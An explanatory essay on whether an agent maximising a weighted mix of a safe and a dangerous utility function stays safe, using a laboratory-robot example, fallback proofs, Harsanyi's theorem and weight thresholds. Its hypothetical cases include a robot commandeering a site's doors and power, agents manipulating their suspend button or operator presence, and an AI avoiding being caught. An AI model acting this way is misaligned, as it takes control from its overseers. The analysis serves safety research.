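# Mixtures of utility functions: is an agent safe if it optimises a safe objective and a dangerous one together?

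## How does doubt about the operators turn two goals into one weighted sum?

A mixture of utility functions is a weighted sum of two objectives, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Mixtures arise when an agent has two goals but can make only one choice. In AI safety, for example, designers may want an agent to behave one way while its operators (the people entitled to oversee, correct or shut it down) are present, and another way if they are gone. An agent that cannot tell which case holds has to serve both goals with a single course of action. Under standard assumptions, it behaves as if it were maximising a mixture of the two, with each goal weighted by the probability the agent assigns to the corresponding case.

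The two objectives in a mixture are called its components. An objective is safe if its best available policy is not catastrophic. To judge whether two safe components always make a safe mixture, or whether a dangerous component is harmless when its weight is small, we first need to know what the sum adds up and what its weights measure.

### Utility, policies and expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When an agent is unsure what a choice will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The total is the expected utility of the choice, and an expected utility maximiser makes the choice with the highest total.

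Arbital's online introduction *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example in which an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take your apple and flip a fair coin, giving you one orange for heads or three plums for tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple, so you should accept.

The usual argument that an agent's preferences should fit a consistent set of numbers is that otherwise the agent can lose something and get nothing in return. For example, a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion will pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accept onion, then accept mushroom again, and end with the original slice and a penny less. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, an AI textbook, presents the positive result that a real number can measure how much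 a rational agent values an outcome, and that these numbers combine with probabilities through expectation.

The model below assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, so its results apply to a real AI system only to the extent that the system's choices resemble such an agent's. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* examines the argument that advanced systems would behave this way. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post about the same assumption, objects that every program behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, so the description rules out very little.

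A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. "Unlock the door" is an action, while "unlock the door if someone knocks, otherwise leave it shut" is a policy. A policy can contain branches, and an agent with two goals would like a separate branch for each.

### The operator-presence model

Let p be the agent's probability that its operators are present. If they are, the agent scores outcomes by the utility function U_P. If they are absent, it scores them by U_A. Written as one function of a possible world w, its utility contains a switch:

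U(w) = U_P(w) if operators are present in w, and U_A(w) if they are absent from w.

To find the expected utility of a policy π, take every world that might result from it, multiply the utility of that world by its probability, and add. Now sort the worlds into those with operators and those without. The probability of any world in the first group is p times its probability given presence. In the second group it is (1 − p) times its probability given absence. Take the common factor out of each group, and what remains is

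EU(π) = p × V_P(π) + (1 − p) × V_A(π),

where V_P(π) is the expected value of U_P under the policy given that operators are present, and V_A(π) is the expected value of U_A given that they are absent. The agent picks the policy that makes this sum largest.

The derivation uses only the ordinary rule for splitting an average into cases. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) applies the same rule with a single utility function. It splits possible worlds by an event with probability p, such as a coin toss or a quantum measurement, and writes the expected utility as the probability-weighted sum of the two parts. The closest published construction with two functions is in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which describes an agent with a shutdown button. The agent's utility is a "normal" function U_N if nobody presses the button and a shutdown function U_S if somebody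 does. The form is the same if the absence of operators takes the place of the button press. The model of operator presence seems to have no standard early source. The *Forum Digest* (2015), which lists one research forum's posts on these ideas up to March of that year, covers shutdown buttons, oracles and artificially altered beliefs, but has no entry for an agent unsure whether its operators are present.

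The model assumes that the agent acts before it knows whether the operators are present, so its policy cannot have a separate branch for each case. It also assumes that the agent cannot change p, so the same weights apply to every policy it compares.

The formula requires only that p be the same for every policy π. If some policies made the operators more likely to be present than others did, p would vary with π, and the agent could gain by raising the probability of whichever case offered it more utility. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes this problem in a system that tries to seize control of its own suspend button. The two goals have to be traded off only because the agent doesn't know whether the operators are present and must choose one course of action for both cases.

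### Two sets of worlds

It is easy to misread the sum as a recipe for one blended utility function, in which every outcome gets p times its U_P value plus (1 − p) times its U_A value. Call that blend M:

M(w) = p × U_P(w) + (1 − p) × U_A(w).

M is a legitimate objective, but it generally differs from the one in the operator-presence model. There, V_P averages only over worlds with operators and V_A only over worlds without them, so the U_P score of events in an empty building has no effect on the agent's choice. An agent that maximised M would give that score weight p. The expected value of M therefore also includes the U_P score of what happens in the operators' absence and the U_A score of what happens in their presence.

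The two objectives agree when a policy leads to the same distribution of outcomes whether or not operators are present. An agent sealed in a room would come close to this if no operator could affect its work before it finished. The objectives differ when operators' actions change the outcomes, which is usually what operators are there to do.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a case of the same confusion, in which an agent is unsure which of several utility functions is correct. For each possible world, the agent multiplies the world's value under each function by the probability that the function is correct in that world. It adds these products, weights the total by the probability of the world, and sums over worlds. The operator-presence model is the special case with two functions, each of which has probability one or zero of being correct in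 any given world.

The paper's worked example, "Cake or Death", is named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. The agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can make either one cake or three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if producing it is the correct goal. Before acting, the agent can ask which goal is correct, and the answer will remove its doubt.

Suppose a designer uses fixed weights of one half in every world. If the agent asks, half the time the answer is "cake" and it bakes one cake, worth 0.5. The other half of the time the answer is "death" and it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If the weights instead depend on the world, a cake counts in full when the answer is "cake", and three deaths count in full when the answer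 is "death". Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent asks. Using fixed weights instead makes the agent avoid guidance it would otherwise seek, although, as Armstrong remarks, the substitution looks unimportant and is easy to make without noticing.

### When the agent can look first

If the agent learns whether operators are present before it acts, its policy can have one branch for when they are present and another for when they are absent. The first branch affects only V_P and the second only V_A, so the best policy combines the best branch for U_P with the best branch for U_A. The value of p therefore doesn't affect what the agent does in either case, as long as both cases are possible.

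Most realistic agents have partial knowledge of which utility function applies. Soares and colleagues give their agent two actions, one before it observes whether the button has been pressed and one after. Only the first action has to serve both functions, because the agent knows which one applies by the time it takes the second.

An agent waiting to learn which of two goals it has can behave in a way that looks unlike either. The *Forum Digest* summarises a proposal for an agent that gives a 50% probability to wanting to maximise some utility function and 50% to wanting to maximise its negative, and that will find out tomorrow which it wants. Today the two goals cancel, because any step that helps one hurts the other equally. But money, energy and influence will be useful whichever goal applies, so the agent spends today gathering them. Adding the two functions outcome by outcome gives zero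 everywhere, which would wrongly predict an agent with no preferences. The sum over policies gives the right answer because it includes what each policy does after the agent learns its goal.

### What a weight means

The value of p does not fully measure how much each goal counts, because utilities have no natural scale. If you double every number in a utility function, or add a million to each, the agent's choices stay the same. *Pinpointing Utility*, a lay explanation of this point, explains that a utility number has meaning only as a ratio between two differences. A utility of 500 for a day as a whale means nothing on its own, but the gap between that day and an ordinary day might be 500 times the gap between an ordinary day and one with a tasty sandwich.

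The freedom to rescale a utility function is harmless when an agent has one goal but not when it has two, because neither function determines how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other. Soares and colleagues make this point about their shutdown function, which assigns one constant to shutting down and a lower constant to anything else. Any two constants in that order encode the same preferences when the function is used alone, but different choices produce different behaviour when it is combined with U_N.

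A result in Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* says exactly how scale and probability trade off. Let X be an event that the agent cannot affect, and suppose it is choosing between two actions, α and ω. The expected gain from α over ω is

P(X) × (gain if X) + P(not X) × (gain if not X).

Doubling the agent's odds on X doubles the first term relative to the second, and the whole expression is divided by 2P(X) + P(not X) so that the probabilities still add up to one. That divisor is positive and the same for every pair of actions, so it never changes which action comes out ahead. If the beliefs stay the same and all utilities in the worlds where X happens are doubled instead, the first term doubles and the second is unchanged, so the agent makes the same choices as it would with doubled odds.

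Suppose P(X) is 0.2, and α beats ω by 6 if X happens but loses by 2 otherwise. The expected gain from choosing α over ω is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4, so the agent takes ω. Doubling the odds of X from 1:4 to 1:2 raises its probability to one third and the gain to 2 − 4/3, or about 0.67. Doubling the utilities within X instead raises the gain to 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.8. Both changes switch the choice to α. The second gain is 1.2 times the first, because 1.2 is the divisor that makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

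Armstrong had in mind a designer who wants an AI to act as if some event were more likely than it is. Giving the AI false beliefs is dangerous, and those beliefs may not last. Changing its utility function produces the same behaviour while its beliefs stay accurate.

In the operator-presence model, p has no behavioural meaning apart from the scales of U_P and U_A. An agent that is 99% sure its operators are present gives U_A a weight of only 0.01. Multiplying U_A by 99 leaves the preferences it encodes unchanged, but the agent then behaves as it would with the original U_A and even odds.

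An observer also can't easily recover p by watching what the agent does. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* describes the usual method. Suppose somebody prefers A to B, and is indifferent between a lottery that gives A with 60% probability and B otherwise, and a bet that gives A if X happens and B if not. Then that person gives X a probability of 60%. The method works when the advantage of A over B is the same whether or not X happens. Here the agent measures that advantage with U_P if the operators are present and with U_A if they are absent. If the advantage is twice as large under U_P, an agent that thinks presence and absence equally likely will bet as if the odds of presence were two to one.

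Stretching U_A can change which policy the agent prefers, because it widens the differences in utility between policies. Adding a constant to U_A raises every policy's total by the same amount, (1 − p) times the constant, so the agent's preferences stay the same. This holds because the agent cannot influence p. If it could, the constant would act as a reward for bringing about absence.

A change of beliefs can also be replaced by a change of utilities more often than the reverse. A reply to *Utility vs Probability* describes an agent's behaviour by a list that gives, for each possible world, the probability of that world times the utility difference between two actions there. Rescaling the utility differences can usually reproduce a change of beliefs, provided the new beliefs do not rule out a world that the old ones allowed and the actions affect outcomes in enough different ways. A change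 of utilities may have no equivalent change of beliefs, because if the new function favours the opposite action in some world, that world's entry changes sign, and probabilities are never negative. Rescaling U_A is therefore equivalent to changing p, but replacing U_A with a different function generally is not.

A goal's "weight of 1%" has no definite meaning until the scales of the utility functions are fixed. One convention is to stretch and shift each function so that its best available policy scores 1 and its worst scores 0. This makes weights comparable within one set of options, but ties them to that set. If someone adds a policy that is far worse under U_A than any existing option, the existing options bunch together near the top of U_A's scale, and the same weight gives U_A less influence over the choice among them. A claim that a weight is tolerable must therefore specify the range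 of the function it applies to.

### A laboratory assistant

Suppose a robot works nights in a chemistry laboratory and is 70% sure that staff are on site. If they are, its goal is U_P, which is to do the work they have approved. If the building is empty, its goal is U_A, which is to have as much useful product as possible by morning. A synthesis is ready to start, but nobody has approved it. The robot can wait for approval, run the full batch, or run half and save the remaining reagents.

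| Policy | Score if staff are present (V_P) | Score if staff are absent (V_A) | Total at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for approval | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Run half the batch | 7 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Run the full batch | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |

The robot holds the synthesis because that option scores slightly higher. A camera on the staff entrance would raise its total to 10 at any value of p, because the robot would hold the synthesis when it saw people and run the full batch when it saw none.

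The agent could reach the same total without learning anything if it had a timer that started the full batch at midnight unless someone cancelled. Any staff present would cancel, and the run would go ahead if the building were empty. The blended function M wrongly scores this option below simply holding the synthesis. At these weights, M assigns 7 to holding and 3 to a full run, so the timer scores only 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8.

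If the robot again has no camera or timer, and the manufacturer doubles every number in U_A, the totals become 7 for holding, 8.5 for the half batch and 6 for the full batch, so the robot runs the half batch. The doubling doesn't change the robot's beliefs or how either goal ranks the three policies. But the robot now acts as it would under the original U_A if it put the probability of staff at 7/13, or about 54%.

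On the original scales, the robot holds when p is above 2/3 and runs the full batch when p is below 4/11, about 36%. Between those values, it runs half the batch, which isn't the best policy for either of its goals.

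## If each objective is safe alone, is the mixture safe?

The answer depends on what "safe" means. If an objective counts as safe whenever its best available policy is not catastrophic, a mixture of two safe objectives can still have a catastrophic best policy, and this can happen across a wide range of weights. But if both objectives rank the same safe policy above every unsafe one, the mixture is safe at every weight.

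### A dangerous compromise

Suppose the laboratory robot has three new options. Under policy A, it asks the staff before each step. Under policy B, it makes as much product as it can from the supplies on its bench. Under policy C, which is unsafe, it takes over the site's stores, doors and power. Both utility functions range from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Safe? | Score if staff are present (V_P) | Score if staff are absent (V_A) | Total |
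|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ask | Yes | 1 | 0 | p |
| B: build | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| C: commandeer | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Asking for approval achieves nothing when no staff are there, and building without it is worth nothing when they are. Taking control of the site helps with either goal and takes up only a tenth of the night. Neither score reflects the danger of C.

A robot that is certain staff are present chooses A, and one that is certain they are absent chooses B, so each objective is safe on its own. But C has the highest total whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9. At p = 0.5, C scores 0.9, while A and B score 0.5 each.

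An objective's safety margin, m, is the amount by which its best safe policy outscores its best unsafe policy. Here m is 0.1 for both objectives. In general, if C scored 1 − m on each objective, it would win for every p between m and 1 − m. Even with a margin of 0.4, C would win for p between 0.4 and 0.6. In this example, the range disappears only when m reaches 0.5.

U_P ranks A first, C second and B last, while U_A ranks B first, C second and A last. Each objective's top policy is safe, but the other objective ranks it last, below C.

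Maximising a weighted sum produces good compromises in the same way. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The robot splits the cake evenly if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives all of it to one person. Most people would want such a robot to split the cake evenly. But the arithmetic would be the same if the option worth 20 to each of them were a catastrophe for somebody else.

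### A safe fallback

A safe fallback is a single safe policy that both objectives rank above every unsafe policy. If the agent has one, no mixture of the two objectives can favour an unsafe policy. To prove this, call the fallback f and let u be any unsafe policy. By assumption,

V_P(f) > V_P(u) and V_A(f) > V_A(u).

Multiply the inequality for V_P by p and the one for V_A by 1 − p, then add them:

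p × V_P(f) + (1 − p) × V_A(f) > p × V_P(u) + (1 − p) × V_A(u).

The result is strict because at least one of the weights is positive. So f scores higher than every unsafe policy whatever p is, and the policy with the highest total must be safe. This applies a lemma from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on when optimal behaviour involves gaining power. By the lemma, if one policy is more valuable than another under each of two reward functions, it is also more valuable under any non-negative combination of them.

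An agent with infinitely many policies may have no best one, and a real agent may not find the best one even if it exists. The proof still works if the fallback policy f beats every unsafe policy by at least a fixed gap g on both objectives. It then also beats them by at least g on the mixture, so any policy less than g below the highest attainable total is safe.

The fallback can rule out C without being the best policy for either objective. Suppose the robot can also run a small trial batch that it can throw away in the morning, and that this scores 0.95 on both objectives. U_P still favours A and U_A still favours B, but the agent no longer chooses C at any weight. The fallback can also rule out C without ever being chosen. If the trial batch scored 0.4 on both objectives and C scored 0.3, the trial batch would outscore C at every weight, but the agent would always choose A or B, because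 one of them always scores at least 0.5.

One way to guarantee a fallback is to require a much stronger kind of safety, in which an objective ranks every safe policy above every unsafe one. If both objectives have this property, any safe policy can serve as the fallback, but only one of them needs it. Suppose U_P has the property, and we know only that U_A's best policy is safe and strictly beats every unsafe one. That policy is then a fallback, because U_A ranks it above every unsafe policy, and U_P does too because it is safe. The mixture is therefore safe at every weight.

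*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses a condition of this stronger kind. Its method learns a family of utility functions from people's choices between trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. The paper shows that, with unlimited data, each learned function ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones. A policy that is optimal for one of these functions then produces only safe trajectories, if safe ones are feasible. The method runs several such policies one after another. The combined behaviour is safe because whether a step is a violation depends on that step alone, and none of the policies takes a step that is a violation.

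When outcomes are uncertain, the fallback condition has to hold for the expected scores of policies, not just for the scores of individual trajectories. Suppose the best safe trajectory scores 10, an ordinary safe one scores 5 and every unsafe one scores 0. A policy with a 90% chance of the best trajectory and a 10% chance of an unsafe one has an expected score of 9, which beats the 5 from a policy that guarantees the ordinary safe one.

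Whether a fallback exists depends on the goals. Doing nothing is usually safe, but it scores near zero on a goal that rewards output, while a dangerous policy may produce a lot. In Soares and colleagues' shutdown agent, shutting down scores highest on the shutdown function, but the normal function may rank it below many unsafe policies. The laboratory robot would have a fallback if there were a camera on the staff entrance. It could look first, then do A if staff are there and B if they are not, which scores 1 on both objectives.

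### Why testing the two ends is not enough

A graph of each policy's total against p shows what happens between the two pure objectives. Each policy is a straight line from its V_A score at p = 0 to its V_P score at p = 1. At any given p, the agent chooses the policy with the highest line. The top edge of the graph, which *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the upper surface, consists of straight segments and bends upwards.

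Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the weights at which a policy does at least as well as a given rival form a single interval. The policy is optimal where the intervals for all its rivals overlap. This overlap is also an interval, although it may be a single point or empty.

So if the same policy is optimal at p = 0 and at p = 1, it is optimal everywhere in between. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* states this as a corollary of its lemma. But if different policies are optimal at the two ends, other policies may be optimal in between, and those may be unsafe even if both ends are safe.

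Testing a few intermediate weights may not reveal the problem either. In the next example, policies A and B are as before, K is a safe compromise and L is unsafe.

| Policy | Safe? | V_P | V_A | Optimal when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | 0 | 1 | below 0.20 |
| K | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 to 0.73 |
| L | No | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| A | Yes | 1 | 0 | above 0.89 |

An engineer who tested the agent at p = 0, p = 0.5 and p = 1 would see B, K and A, which are all safe, but an agent that was 80% sure its operators were present would choose L. Tests at particular weights can still be informative if they show which policy the agent chooses as well as whether it is safe. If the engineer saw K at 0.3 and 0.7, K would have to be optimal at every weight in between.

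A fallback guarantees safety at every weight, but an agent can be safe without one. Suppose the robot has only A, B and C, and C scores 0.45 on both objectives. Neither A nor B beats C on both, so there is no single fallback. The robot still never chooses C, because the better of A and B scores at least 0.5 at every weight. A fair coin toss between A and B scores 0.5 on both objectives, so it beats C on both.

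For an agent with finitely many policies, the mixture is safe at every weight exactly when, for each unsafe policy, some random combination of safe policies scores strictly higher on both objectives. The combination may differ from one unsafe policy to another. This follows from a theorem in game theory, which *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) presents as a result about a player who is unsure what an opponent will do. An option is never a best response, whatever the player believes, exactly when some randomised option does strictly better against every move the opponent might make. Here the opponent's two moves are "operators present" and "operators absent", and the player's belief is p.

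One proof represents each option by a point whose coordinates are its payoffs, an approach that *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024) attributes to Bernheim. With two objectives, each policy is a point in the plane, with V_P on the horizontal axis and V_A on the vertical axis. Randomising between policies fills in the region between their points. If no part of this region lies both above and to the right of an unsafe policy u, you can draw a straight line through u with the whole region on one side and everything above and to the right of u on the other. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights at which no policy scores higher than u.

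### Harsanyi's theorem and Pareto optimality

A theorem in welfare economics limits which formulas could replace the weighted sum to avoid dangerous compromises between objectives. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a society's ranking of uncertain prospects should depend on its members' rankings. His theorem assumes that the society and each of its members maximise expected utility.

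Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out how the conclusion gets stronger as more conditions are added:

- If society is indifferent whenever every member is indifferent, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. Some of the weights may be negative.
- If society also ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every member does, the weights are non-negative.
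- If, in addition, society strictly prefers a prospect that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the weights are positive.

The weights are unique, apart from a common scale factor, if for each member there is some pair of prospects where only that member prefers one to the other.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries and neither likes coconuts. Compare two coin tosses. In one, either both people get their preferred fruit or both get coconuts. In the other, one person gets their preferred fruit and the other gets a coconut, and the coin decides who is lucky. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so each of them is indifferent between the tosses. Society must then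 be indifferent as well. Since society also maximises expected utility,

½ U(both lucky) + ½ U(neither lucky) = ½ U(only Ann lucky) + ½ U(only Bob lucky).

If we set the utility of neither Ann nor Bob being lucky to zero, the utility of both being lucky is the utility of Ann being lucky plus the utility of Bob being lucky.

Philosophers dispute what Harsanyi's theorem implies for ethics. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Sen and others object to using it as an argument for utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list critics who reject at least one of its premises. For an artificial agent, the theorem can be read as a constraint on design. If the agent maximises expected utility and respects every preference that its two components share, it is maximising a weighted sum of their utility functions.

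*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that acts for all of humanity, argues that combining people's preferences in any way other than a weighted sum can lead the AI to a choice that is worse for every one of them. A weighted sum rules out such choices, but it doesn't protect against a harm that none of the component utility functions counts.

In Harsanyi's theorem, all members share beliefs and each evaluates every outcome, as both functions do in the blend M. The operator-presence model instead works as if one member were certain that the operators are present and the other certain that they are absent. Critch and Russell extend the theorem to members with different beliefs. They prove this by imagining a hidden coin toss that decides which member's beliefs are true, with the weights as the probabilities. An agent that is unsure whether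 its operators are present faces a problem of exactly this form.

Their result concerns Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy scores at least as high on both objectives and higher on one. When the agent can randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the objectives for some choice of weights. Conversely, any policy that maximises the sum with two positive weights is Pareto-optimal. This can fail if one weight is zero, because when two policies tie on the other objective, the agent may pick the one that scores lower on the objective it ignores.

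The result depends on whether the agent can randomise. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines whether a weighted sum can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when an agent has several possible models of the world. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives an example where a weighted sum can't. A mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with some of both. The mixed site may be Pareto-optimal among the three and still have a lower weighted sum than one of the other sites at every set of weights, as C did when it scored 0.45 on both objectives.

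Pareto optimality does not guarantee safety. In the original example, with C at 0.9 on both objectives, all three policies are Pareto-optimal, and the weights determine which one the robot chooses. Suppose the robot could also switch itself off, which scores 0.2 on both. Commandeering the site would score higher than switching off on both objectives, so a designer who approved every change that lowered neither score would approve a catastrophe.

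The theorem also does not specify how to choose the weights. *A fungibility theorem*, a forum post, presents a similar result without assuming that the agent already maximises expected utility. A commenter on the post points out that a sensible procedure might use different weights for different sets of options. The commenter's example is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks a compromise according to how much each side gains compared with having no deal. Under such a procedure, adding an option can change the weights as well as the list of policies, so the agent may later use different weights from the ones a designer found to be safe.

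### Tossing a coin between two optimisers

A designer could also build a separate optimiser for each of two objectives and toss a weighted coin to decide which one runs. This mixes policies, whereas optimising a weighted sum of the objectives mixes utilities. The two methods can produce very different behaviour even with the same weights.

Alexander, Quarel and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, study this kind of mixture. They start from sortition, the practice of choosing officials by lottery. The combined agent picks one of the original agents at random at the start and acts as that agent for the whole interaction, rather than choosing again at each step. Suppose one agent always goes left around an obstacle and the other always goes right. An agent that chose between them at every step could zigzag into the obstacle, even though both original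 agents avoid it.

In the paper's framework, an agent is a function from past events to probabilities of actions, so it can't store the result of a coin toss. The paper gets the same behaviour by treating the agent's own past actions as evidence. At the first step, an equal mixture of a left-going agent and a right-going agent goes left or right with probability one half each. Once it has gone left, only the left-going agent could have produced that history, so the mixture keeps going left.

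Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of any history under the mixed agent is the weighted average of its probabilities under the original agents. The expected total reward is a weighted average too. They describe this as a guarantee against unexpected emergent behaviour, because the original agents' weaknesses can't compound one another.

The probability of catastrophe is therefore also a weighted average. If the coin chooses between A and B, the robot never commandeers the site, whatever the weights. If the coin chooses between a safe optimiser and one that always causes a catastrophe, and picks the dangerous one with probability 5%, the probability of catastrophe is 5%.

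A similar rule applies when safety means keeping an expected cost below a limit, because a weighted average of costs that are all below the limit is also below it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses this rule to infer from demonstrations known to be safe that a policy is also safe if its average behaviour matches a weighted average of the demonstrations' behaviour.

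Unlike the coin, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of utilities either always chooses an unsafe policy or never does at any given weights, leaving ties aside. With A, B and C, it always chooses C for p between 0.1 and 0.9, even though neither optimiser would choose C on its own. The agent can also be safer than the coin. Suppose a safe objective scores a safe policy 1 and an unsafe policy 0, and a dangerous objective reverses those scores. With a weight of 5% on the dangerous objective, the safe policy scores 0.95 and the unsafe one 0.05, so the agent never chooses the unsafe policy. With a weight of 60%, it always chooses the unsafe policy.

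Tossing a coin reduces performance. A fair toss between A and B scores only 0.5 on each objective, even if a safe compromise would score 0.95 on both, because neither optimiser would choose the compromise. Tossing a coin for the whole cake gives Alice and Bob an expected 15 each, while an even split would give them 20 each.

A designer who wants the coin toss has to build it in, because an agent that maximises the weighted sum has no reason to adopt it. The total for a random choice between two policies is the average of their totals, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.

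The coin toss also doesn't depend on whether the staff are in the building. If it selects the optimiser for U_A while they are there, the robot will carry out a policy whose U_A score depended only on nights when the building was empty. The coin toss is safe only if each optimiser's policy is safe whether or not the staff are there.

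## How small must the weight on a dangerous objective be?

A weight of 5% on the dangerous objective did no harm in the last example because the unsafe policy scored one point lower than the safe one on the safe objective. If the gap had been a hundredth of a point, the same weight could have led the agent to choose the unsafe policy. How small the weight must be therefore depends on the safety margin of the safe objective and the range of the dangerous one.

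### The threshold

Let S be the safe objective, D the dangerous one and e the weight on D. The agent maximises

(1 − e) × S + e × D.

Both utilities are bounded, meaning their values stay between a fixed minimum and maximum. As before, m is the amount by which S's best safe policy outscores its best unsafe policy. R is the range of D, its maximum minus its minimum. If D were unbounded, R would be infinite and the argument below would fail.

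Take the safe policy that S scores highest, and call it s. Compare it with any unsafe policy u. On S, s leads u by at least m. On D, u leads s by at most R. So on the mixture, s leads u by at least

(1 − e) × m − e × R.

If this number is positive, s outscores every unsafe policy, and the agent's choice must be safe. The agent may not choose s itself, because D may favour some other safe policy. Rearranging the condition gives

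e < m / (m + R).

An equivalent form is e/(1 − e) < m/R, so the odds on D must be smaller than the ratio of the margin to the range. With R = 1, the results are:

| Safety margin m | The mixture is certainly safe if e is below |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,001 |
| 0 | no positive weight |

If S is the probability that a task succeeds, a margin of 0.01 means that the best safe plan is one percentage point more likely to succeed than the best unsafe plan.

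The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It allows for the worst case, in which the unsafe policy that scores highest on S also has the highest score on D, and s has the lowest. For the laboratory robot that could ask, build or commandeer, U_P has a margin of 0.1 and U_A has a range of 1, so the formula guarantees safety while the weight on U_A is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. The robot actually stays safe up to 10%, because commandeering scores 0.9 on U_A rather than 1. A designer who knows D's scores can replace R with the largest amount by which any unsafe policy outscores s on D.

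The forum post *very different very adequate outcomes* describes an AI that gives weight q to people's preferences and 1 − q to their pleasure. It suggests that any q from 5% to 95% would give acceptable results, while values closer to 0% or 100% risk disaster. A commenter asks why 5% isn't too close to 0%. Under the formula, a 5% weight on a dangerous objective is guaranteed to be harmless only if m is more than 1/19 of R.

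Rescaling a function to run from 0 to 1 makes its scale depend on the available options, so adding one very bad outcome can shrink the safety margin. Suppose S runs from 0 to 10 and scores the safe policy 1 point above the unsafe one. After rescaling, that margin is 0.1. If someone then adds an outcome that S scores at −990, the range of S grows to 1,000 and the rescaled margin falls to 0.001. The tolerable weight on D falls from 1 in 11 to 1 in 1,001, although the two policies are still 1 point apart on the original scale.

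### Breaking ties

A margin of zero (m = 0) differs in kind from a very small one. Suppose S is 1 if the robot has 100 grams of product ready by morning and 0 otherwise. The robot can follow the approved procedure or take over the site, and either is certain to produce the 100 grams. D measures how much computing power the robot controls, and is 0 for the approved procedure and 1 for the takeover.

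| Policy | S | D | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved procedure | 1 | 0 | 1 − e |
| Takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The takeover policy scores e points higher than the approved one. S adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect the difference. Even if e is one in a billion, a maximiser will choose the takeover, because its total is a billionth of a point higher. Reducing e makes the lead smaller but never reverses it. At e = 0 the two policies tie, and S gives the robot no reason to prefer the approved one.

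With finitely many policies, a small enough e produces the same choices as a lexicographic ordering, which ranks policies by S and uses D only to break exact ties. However small a designer makes D's weight, as long as it is positive, D alone still determines the choice among policies that tie on S.

The forum post *unoptimised vs antioptimised* argues that an agent content with lazy success may still optimise the universe, because nothing penalises it for doing so. A safe design therefore has to score that behaviour below lazy success, which means m must be positive. The post describes this as hard to achieve, because an agent can cause a great deal of optimisation through minor actions, such as creating another agent.

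A saturating utility function, which stops rising once the agent has obtained a certain amount of something, systematically produces exact ties that would be rare if utility functions were arbitrary. If S rises with each gram of product up to 100 and then stays flat, every policy that is sure to reach 100 grams achieves the maximum value of S, including policies that keep going afterwards. The robot weighs its effect on S against its effect on D until it reaches the target, after which only D changes.

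*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to agents with many goals. A person's desire for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but their desire to make the world better isn't, so the sum of the two isn't satisfiable either. An AI with dozens of satisfied goals and one unsatisfied goal would still prefer to spend all remaining resources on that one.

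That conclusion holds only if the satisfied goals are unaffected by how the agent uses the rest. If S also lost points whenever the robot took over the site, takeover and the approved procedure would not tie under S, even if both met the production target. The supplement expresses doubt that an AI would have such a concern for people. It argues that a powerful AI would give up only a little by leaving humanity alone, but would still need some reason to do it.

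The threat of losing what the agent already has can also restore the margin. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving an AI the cheap things it wants, such as a high score on its task, for as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. The post considers an AI whose preferences are 90% cheap to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the cheap preferences are satisfied, the ambitious ones determine nearly all of the AI's choices, except that the cheap ones still give it a strong reason to avoid being caught.

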